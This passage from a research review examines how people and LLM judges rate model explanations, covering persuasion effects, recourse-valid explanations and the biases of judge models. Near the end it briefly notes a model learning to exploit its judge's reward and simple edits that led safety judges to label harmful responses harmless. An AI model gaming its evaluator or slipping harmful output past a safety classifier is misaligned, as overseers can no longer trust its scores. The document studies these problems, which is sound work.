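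People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each of the 200 answers with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, for 3,000 ratings in all. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no rationale. They also had 17 language models rate the same answers. The table shows the average change from the ratings without a rationale.

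| Raters and dataset | For: right answer | For: wrong answer | Against: right answer | Against: wrong answer | Both: right answer | Both: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Social IQa | -0.26 | +0.47 | -1.39 | -0.49 | -0.75 | +0.05 |
| People, CommonsenseQA | -0.44 | +0.45 | -1.08 | -0.45 | -0.65 | -0.17 |
| OpenAI models, Social IQa | +0.26 | +0.88 | -1.70 | -0.74 | -0.60 | +0.16 |
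| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | +0.25 | +1.03 | -1.74 | -0.76 | -0.54 | +0.25 |
| Other models, Social IQa | +0.42 | +0.82 | -1.09 | -0.45 | -0.32 | +0.22 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | +0.31 | +0.92 | -1.21 | -0.47 | -0.36 | +0.30 |

When people read an argument for an answer, they rated wrong answers as more plausible but right answers as less plausible. Without a rationale, they rated right answers about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones on Social IQa and 1.9 points higher on CommonsenseQA. When every answer came with an argument in its favour, the gap fell to just over 1 point on both.

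Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary, so an argument that something obvious is "plausible" may imply that it is only plausible and introduce doubt. Unlike people's ratings, the language models' ratings rose for right answers as well as wrong ones. The models also responded about twice as strongly as people to arguments for wrong answers. The OpenAI models reacted more strongly than the others to arguments against an answer, possibly because GPT-4o wrote the arguments.

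The drop in people's ratings of right answers is less certain than the effect on wrong answers. It depends on a comparison with ratings from the earlier study, and on Social IQa the overall shift in ratings after an argument in favour was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). The effect on wrong answers also appears within the new ratings, where people rated wrong answers an average of 2.81 and 2.86 on the two datasets after an argument in favour, but 1.85 and 1.96 after an argument against. Rationale length had almost no relation to how far the ratings moved, so wordier arguments do not explain the result.

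People rated single answers, so the study doesn't show how often they would have chosen a wrong one. Right answers still had a higher average rating than wrong ones in every condition. But people know everyday situations well, and a rationale could probably shift their judgement more on a subject they know little about.

This is a problem for preference judgements when the two rationales support different answers. A voter who doesn't know the answer can only go by which rationale seems right, and may choose one that makes a wrong answer seem right. This could have affected the votes from Chatbot Arena and the overall preferences for MaRio, but not the votes that Wiegreffe and colleagues collected.

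### Accuracy with explanations from newer models

Several studies from 2026 measure both what people think of a model's explanations and how well they judge its answers with them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The graduates could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. Each condition had 25 participants.

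| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
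| Answer and the full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |

Readers found the one-sided argument helpful most often, but it also led them to accept the most wrong answers. The full reasoning got the lowest helpfulness ratings, yet readers judged answers as accurately with it as with arguments on both sides. When readers found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Accuracy followed the opposite pattern with arguments on both sides, where readers judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 50.9% when they did not.

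The paper concludes that only arguments on both sides helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but readers of the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The study also had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, so the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about 14 points, more than the gap between the one-sided and two-sided arguments.

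*Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some support for two-sided arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who read a model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. In Palta and colleagues' study, however, arguments on both sides narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. Participants mostly knew the answer already, so an argument against it could do little except create doubt.

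*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also found that the most popular format was not the one in which people spotted errors most accurately. The researchers had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and inserted an error into some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for errors and said which format they preferred. The most popular, with 26% of the votes, was a plan followed by its execution. Readers of this format located the error 57.1% of the time and wrongly saw an error in 19.2% of the correct solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly saw one in 7.7% of the correct solutions.

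Plain reasoning was nearly as popular, though, with 22% of the votes, a difference of only two people. The difference in false alarms may also reflect only a few solutions, since the percentages are consistent with 5 and 2 out of 26. The difference in finding errors is too large to dismiss this way, but it may partly depend on where the researchers put the errors.

A larger experiment found a similar split. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divided a model's solutions to maths problems into steps that readers could check separately. Eighty people saw either these solutions or ordinary ones, and half of the solutions were wrong. Readers rated the structured solutions more useful (5.83 out of 7, against 5.43) but judged fewer of them correctly (62%, against 68%), though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.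 The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

Making an explanation more persuasive did not help people answer correctly either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but much of the increase was in cases where the prediction was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because readers distrusted their exaggerated language.

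Explanations can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted flaws into models' reasoning about moral situations and showed it to 800 people. Readers tended to trust reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed, and examined it less closely when the tone was confident.

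The clearest exception is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026). Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of GPT-5's predictions. The researchers chose the questions so that 60% of the predictions were right. People who saw only the prediction answered 48.5% of the questions correctly. Those who also read GPT-5's explanation answered 72.5% correctly, which was higher than GPT-5's own accuracy. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy to only 55.5%.

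GPT-5's explanations improved people's responses to both right and wrong predictions. Readers agreed with 89.2% of the right predictions, compared with 62.5% for people who saw the prediction alone. When the prediction was wrong, readers found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without an explanation, so they still answered incorrectly more than half the time. Readers also rated these explanations highest for clarity, so in this case the explanations they liked also helped them.

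The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven people answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing a model's prediction. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

The difference may be whether readers can check the explanation. An LSAT logic question contains all the information needed to answer it in writing, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and a few facts about a student don't determine the student's exam result. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) fits this account. People checking AI-generated answers against documents worked faster when given either a model's explanation or relevant passages from the source. With the passages,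 they were about as accurate as when they read the whole document, but the explanations led them to rely too much on the AI and make more mistakes.

### When being convincing is the right goal

Accuracy can't be measured when a question has no correct answer. *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) studies rationales for choosing the better of two arguments on the same side of a controversial topic. In one pair, both arguments oppose mandatory flu vaccination, one because people have a right to control their own bodies and the other because compulsion might make people distrust medicine. People can reasonably disagree about which is better. The researchers argue that a tool for debaters is more useful if it can give a convincing reason for its recommendation.

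Nine language models each chose one argument from each pair and wrote a rationale for the choice. The researchers kept the 30 pairs on which every model chose the argument that human annotators had preferred, which left 270 rationales. Three crowdworkers first judged, yes or no, whether each rationale was coherent and did more than repeat the argument. A rationale that failed counted as unpersuasive. Workers then compared the remaining rationales in pairs and judged whether each one criticized the rejected argument ("contrast") and added anything new.

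| Judgement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Valid and not a repetition | 0.76 |
| Criticizes the rejected argument | 0.82 |
| Adds something new | 0.31 |
| More persuasive of two rationales | 0.56 |

Agreement on the validity check was lower in the first trial, with an alpha of 0.53. The researchers then rewrote the guidelines and removed workers who failed hidden test questions. Workers who had not passed a qualifying test reached only 0.17 on contrast and 0.18 on new information. Selecting and testing workers therefore produced high agreement on contrast but helped much less with new information, which also had low agreement in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study.

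Workers found the rationales of Llama2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, the most persuasive, ahead of GPT-4's. Contrast best predicted persuasiveness, followed by length, and new information mattered least. Among rationales of similar length, contrast was still more common in the persuasive ones, but new information was not. However, Joshi and colleagues had found that distinguishing between the possible answers had little influence on whether a rationale helped people.

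Elaraby and colleagues found no significant relation between how persuasive a model's rationales were and how often the model chose the argument that people preferred. But the comparison included only a handful of models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relation. The researchers also did not test whether the rationales changed anyone's mind. Every rationale in the human study supported the preferred argument, so the study could not show whether a persuasive rationale would lead people to choose the weaker one. The researchers warn that someone could use persuasive rationales to promote biased or false claims.

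Plausibility is also a reasonable goal when the answer is already known, as when a teacher explains the solution to an exercise or a researcher adds explanations to a dataset. Joshi and colleagues' test would be of little use here, because most people who know the answer will be right both before and after reading the rationale, which will then count as "unsure". Asking which explanation is more convincing shows what readers find satisfying, without the risk of favouring one that persuades them of a wrong answer. Neither method shows that the reasons are true, since Joshi and colleagues counted even the rationale that misdated the Harlem Renaissance as useful.

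A filter or model trained on people's votes on explanations for known answers learns what makes an explanation convincing. A developer might then use it to select or write explanations of a model's own answers. Some of those answers will be wrong, and convincing explanations could make the errors harder to notice.

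## Language models as judges of explanations

Every new set of explanations needs new human ratings, so many researchers now use a large language model (LLM) as the judge instead. The prompt contains the question, the answer, one or two explanations, and the criteria. The judge scores an explanation or picks the better of two, often with a short justification. Li and colleagues used LLM judges to score responses on twelve attributes, and Wang, Liu and colleagues used one to match a model's reasons with an expert's.

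A language model judge avoids several weaknesses of other automatic scores. It needs no reference rationale, so it can accept a good reason that no annotator wrote down, such as that a girl is happy because her team just scored. It also needs no gold label or specially trained evaluator, so it can rate an explanation of why a poem works. Developers can change what it measures by rewriting the criteria, whereas BLEU always measures shared words. Other researchers can rerun the evaluation with the same model, prompt and settings, but they can't reassemble the same group of crowdworkers.

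### Agreement with people on coarse and fine scales

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of the method, using a 2023 version of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers took 300 explanations written by people, 100 each from e-SNLI, LIAR-PLUS (justifications for fact-checkers' verdicts on public claims) and Latent Hatred (explanations of why a post is implicitly hateful). Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity.

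Crowdworkers agreed little better than chance, with an alpha of 0.14. The researchers therefore trained seven graduate students, who reached an alpha of 0.72. Three students rated each explanation, and the work took 30 hours in total and cost $450. ChatGPT also rated each explanation three times, which took two hours and cost $2. The alpha between its three runs was 0.74, which measures only the model's consistency with itself and shows that its ratings changed noticeably between runs.

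The rank correlation between ChatGPT's ratings and the students' ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, depending on the dataset and the quality. Huang and colleagues then grouped the ratings into two levels (low and high), three levels, or all seven, and measured how often ChatGPT chose the students' level. The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the three datasets and both qualities, where 1 means perfect agreement.

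| Scale | ChatGPT | Always guessing the most common level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Three levels | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Seven levels | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The paper concludes that ChatGPT agrees with people better on coarser scales, but coarser scales also make it easier to agree without reading the explanations. ChatGPT's advantage over always giving the same rating was smallest with two levels and largest with seven. Rating every explanation of a hateful post as good would have matched the students about as well as ChatGPT did. A high F1 on a set with hardly any bad explanations is therefore little evidence that ChatGPT can filter them out.

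In a second experiment, the students and ChatGPT compared pairs of explanations and said which was more informative or clearer, or that the two were equal. The correct answers came from the student group's own earlier ratings, which gave the students an advantage. They scored 4.6 points of F1 higher than ChatGPT on informativeness, but ChatGPT scored 3.1 points higher on clarity. On the informativeness of explanations from e-SNLI and Latent Hatred, however, ChatGPT's F1 was below 0.40 even when the students' ratings were three points apart.

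Adding an example to the prompt improved ChatGPT's results on the pairwise task but worsened them on the seven-point scale. When the prompt included the most similar explanation that the students had already rated, F1 on the pairwise task rose by an average of 5.1 points for informativeness and 14.5 for clarity. On the seven-point scale, the same kind of example increased ChatGPT's average error on all three datasets.

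### Explanations that a program can check

Measuring how often a language model judge agrees with people can't show which is right when they disagree. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) avoids this problem by using explanations of why a system with fixed rules denied a request. A program can work out the consequences of these explanations.

In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars the family. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. The explanation is true but leaves out the home, so a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be denied.

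Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if the person could get the request allowed by changing only the facts it cites. Let x be the denied request, Δ the cited facts that the person may change, and D the function that returns the decision. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is some request y such that

D(y) = ALLOW, and y is identical to x in every fact outside Δ.

Facts that define the request don't count towards Δ. For example, telling a student to apply for a different kind of aid doesn't explain how to get the kind they applied for.

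In this framework, a reason is a minimal set of facts that is enough for a denial. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites no fact from some reason, that reason still leads to a denial after the person changes the cited facts. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts can help, the remaining facts must be enough for a denial, so they contain a reason that the explanation missed.

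The family's two reasons share no fact, so an explanation has to mention both the assets and the home. One reason is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. For example, if two rules apply only to people outside a certain team, joining the team gets around both.

The study used seven rule systems: US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four policies for software systems. In six of them, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the denials with several reasons. Twenty language models explained the denials, another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could help. Arunkumar also labelled the facts in 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same final verdict as the model's for 95% of them.

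When a denial had several reasons, the share of recourse-valid explanations ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five strongest commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more reasons. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person still denied after acting on them.

### Why the judge's question mattered

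Three judges then rated 2,800 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on three questions:

- **Correctness:** are the reasons true of this case under the policy?
- **Outcome:** if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and nothing else, would the request be allowed?
- **Quality:** how good is the explanation overall for the person who was denied?

Arunkumar used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each rating separated recourse-valid explanations from the others. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counted as half. A perfect judge scores 1. A random judge scores 0.5, and a judge that gives nearly everything the same rating scores close to that. For example, if a judge gives a 5 to 90% of valid explanations and 80% of invalid ones, and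 a 4 to the rest, its AUROC is only 0.55.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The high marks for correctness may be justified, since most of the explanations did give a true reason. In the housing case, a judge can answer the correctness question by comparing the family's assets with the limit. To answer the outcome question, it has to apply the rules again as if the family had fewer assets, which brings up the home. The same model, with the same information, can therefore miss the problem or find it depending on the question in the prompt.

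The three judges approved similar shares of the explanations as correct and gave outcome ratings in the same format, so the ratings alone would not have shown which judge to trust. Comparing the judges with each other would have shown that they disagreed, but not which was right. Only the comparison with the program's answers showed that GPT-6 Luna's outcome ratings were nearly perfect and Qwen3.8-27B's were poor.

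The table also overstates how accurate the quality ratings are. The judges answered all three questions in one reply, with quality last. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 of the explanations again with a separate prompt for each question, the AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while the AUROC for outcome barely changed. Part of the quality rating's accuracy had come from the judge answering the outcome question just before it.

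Rewording the request affected the models that wrote the explanations differently. When Arunkumar asked three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change, the share of recourse-valid explanations hardly moved. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the share by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%.

Recourse validity is a lenient standard. An explanation that cites every changeable fact always passes, even if it doesn't help the reader see which facts matter. An explanation can also pass if it cites the right facts but suggests the wrong change. For the three small models, 25% to 34% of the explanations were recourse-valid, but a program that followed their advice exactly got the request allowed in only 17% to 21% of cases.

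The outcome question also nearly restates the definition, so the AUROC of 0.97 shows that a strong judge can carry out a well-defined check, not that it can recognize a good explanation in general. For a CommonsenseQA rationale, a similar question might be whether the stated facts rule out the other options. No program can compute the right answer to that question, so researchers would have to test the judge against people again.

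### Two comparisons with human ratings

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested judges on explanations that differed only slightly in quality. They studied quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, each in its original form and three quantized forms, explained their labels for e-SNLI sentence pairs. Forty-eight people rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, with an alpha of 0.71. Three language models then rated explanations of the same items. The table shows the averages over all twelve versions of Qwen2.5, calculated from the published figures.

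| Rater | Trustworthiness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 3.6 | 4.8 |

A lenient judge can still be useful if it ranks explanations in the right order, but none of the three judges' ratings correlated significantly with people's ratings on either quality. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B ranked the twelve versions similarly for trustworthiness (rank correlation 0.94), while Gemma3-27B's ratings had almost no relation to theirs.

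The lack of significant correlations is only weak evidence against the judges. With twelve model versions, a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The highest was 0.51, so moderate agreement remains possible. But DeepSeek-R1 clearly failed to detect differences that people saw. It gave five of the versions a perfect average of 5.00 for trustworthiness, while people's averages for those five ranged from 2.97 to 3.38. For the smallest model, people trusted the original's explanations more than those of a compressed version (3.47 versus 2.98), but DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both rated the compressed version slightly higher.

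Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the judges may have responded to surface features such as length and fluency when the real differences were small.

Agreement was higher in *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), but there GPT-5.4 rated the output of methods for explaining prediction models, not free-text rationales. These outputs included SHAP values and counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for a different prediction. GPT-5.4 rated each output from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and actionability (how much it helps someone take the right next step). Forty-eight people rated four of the same text outputs, all from one case about a telephone customer. Across the 32 combinations of output and quality, the rank correlation between GPT-5.4's average ratings and people's was 0.693.

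That figure combines agreement about which qualities score highest with agreement about which outputs are best. If the judge and the people both gave every output more points for clarity than for actionability, the correlation would rise even if they disagreed about which output was clearest. Within single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.0 for transparency and perceived simplicity to -0.894 for actionability. Each of these depends on only four outputs, and two random orderings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. The study therefore gives some evidence that the judge can identify what this kind of output is generally good and bad at, but little evidence that it can pick the best output.

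The prompts also assigned the judge the point of view of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. This role accounted for about 71% of the variation in its ratings of simplicity. The comparison with people averaged over all four roles, so it doesn't show whether real managers or end users would give the same ratings as the judge did in their roles.

The judge also rated faithfulness, although it saw only the output and some background on the model. One technical test of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and measures how much the model's prediction changes. The judge's ratings had a correlation of -0.13 with this test, and of 0.66 to 0.75 with measures of whether explanations stay the same when the input changes slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that the higher correlations may only reflect a general difference between two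 of the methods. They recommend using the judge to screen large numbers of explanations and having people check the important cases.

### Are the ratings valid?

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before finding out what these judges measure. The paper uses two ideas from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

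Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its ratings correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this works only if the human ratings are valid, and that studies often collect them using vague or inconsistent criteria. Their main example is SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies compared these ratings with those of judges that saw one or two summaries at a time, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and had different definitions of fluency or none, so the correlations are hard to interpret.

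Studies of explanations also define "informative" differently. Huang and colleagues defined an informative explanation as one whose content was relevant to understanding the reasoning, while Li and colleagues defined it as one that added relevant details. A judge that agrees with people under one definition might not agree with them under the other.

The paper also questions whether judges follow the criteria they receive. It cites evidence that they often depart from the definition of a criterion they are given and confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A judge's justification for its score doesn't establish whether it followed the criteria, because the justification is itself a free-text rationale and can make the score look valid without showing what produced it. The studies that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed checked whether such justifications were coherent or consistent,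 but not whether they were faithful.

The wide use of language models as judges raises other objections. Cheap ratings could take income from crowdworkers, and running large models uses energy and water. When a developer uses similar models to create training data and to evaluate the trained model, its scores may rise because it has learned to produce what the judge rates highly.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges with five kinds of prompt on 534 items. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses, such as whether a response encouraged harm or was correct according to a reference. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with the human labels. A single annotator assigned these labels, so the study doesn't show how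 closely a second person would have agreed. The study also didn't cover rationales, and its questions were narrower than whether an explanation is good.

Arunkumar's result is a stronger reply because it doesn't depend on human opinion. On the outcome question, two judges agreed closely with a program's calculated answers. Validity therefore has to be established for each judge and question, and it is sometimes high. Judges should also be compared with the human raters who are realistically available, who are often not trained experts. The crowdworkers in Huang and colleagues' first attempt agreed so little that their ratings were unusable.

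Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that judges could be valuable when researchers use them properly, for instance to spare people from reading harmful material. Their remaining criticism is that many researchers use a judge without first testing it on the question they want answered. The good results of Biskupski and Kleber and of Arunkumar both came from such tests.

### Known biases and the usual remedies

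LLM judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, which can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good explanations 60% of the time. If a new system's explanations always come first, the new system wins by 60% to 40% without being any better. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, and to count a win only if the same explanation wins both times. In this example, if the two runs were independent, each system would win 24% of the comparisons and the other 52% would be ties. Swapping removes the false lead, but it doubles the number of judgements needed and leaves fewer comparisons with a winner.

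The drop in GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings shows that the order of questions also matters. Researchers can avoid this effect by asking each question in a separate prompt, but they may not always want to, because the earlier question made Luna's later ratings more accurate.

Language models also tend to give longer responses higher ratings. To correct for this, researchers can compare explanations of similar length or adjust scores statistically for length. Both methods can overcorrect, since the extra length may be useful. A more informative test is to pad an explanation with repetition and see whether its rating rises.

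A third bias is that judges favour text generated by themselves or by related models. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that this bias is stronger the more closely the models are related. Arunkumar's three judges had each generated some of the explanations they rated, and excluding those changed no AUROC by more than 0.005. This is only weak evidence against the bias, because each judge had generated just 140 of the 2,800 explanations it rated, so even a clear bias towards them could hardly have changed the overall figure. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different developer than the models under test.

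Some researchers use several judges, sometimes called a jury, and average their ratings. This reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors they share. In the quantization study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with each other but both gave much higher ratings than people did, so their average would also have been too high. Other researchers ask the judge to reason before scoring, which has raised agreement with people in several studies. Others have a second judge review the first one's verdict.

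None of these remedies shows whether a judge is measuring the right thing. To test this, researchers need a sample of explanations with trustworthy labels, from people or from an exact check. The sample can be fairly small. If a judge agrees with 80 of 100 labels, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to reject a poor judge but too large to choose between two good ones. The sample also needs plenty of bad explanations, because otherwise a judge that approves everything will seem accurate.

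A judge's biases matter more when a developer trains a model to raise the judge's score, because the model can learn to exploit them. Ramnath and colleagues' model did this when they rewarded it for factual accuracy. Even without such training, simple changes to harmful responses have led some safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless.

### No standard judge for rationales

No judge model or prompt has become standard for rating rationales. The four studies in this table that had judges rate explanations share no model or set of criteria.

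| Study | Judges | Qualities | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo | Informativeness, clarity | 1–7 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma3-27B | Trustworthiness, coherence | 1–5 |
| Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Eight, including clarity and actionability | 1–7 |
| Arunkumar | GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.8-27B | Correctness, outcome, quality | 1–5 |

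Some developers have trained models for judging, which could in principle give everyone the same instrument. TIGERScore, a version of Meta's Llama 2, looks for mistakes in a text and subtracts between 0.5 and 5 points for each, so a text with no detected mistakes scores 0. The quantization study used it alongside the three general judges. TIGERScore gave the same average score, -0.13, to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and to the compressed version that people trusted less. Prometheus 2 is designed to accept a user's own criteria, but Biskupski and Kleber got unexpected results with every prompt except the one its developers supply.

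A standard prompt would be hard to agree on because the best prompt depends on the model, as Biskupski and Kleber found across five kinds of prompt. They also had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked some of the texts, and to adapt their software to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often made small errors in the requested output format. A standard model would soon be out of date, and if its developer withdrew it, nobody could reproduce the earlier scores. Researchers who use a judge therefore have to report the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings, and test that combination on the kind of explanation they are studying.
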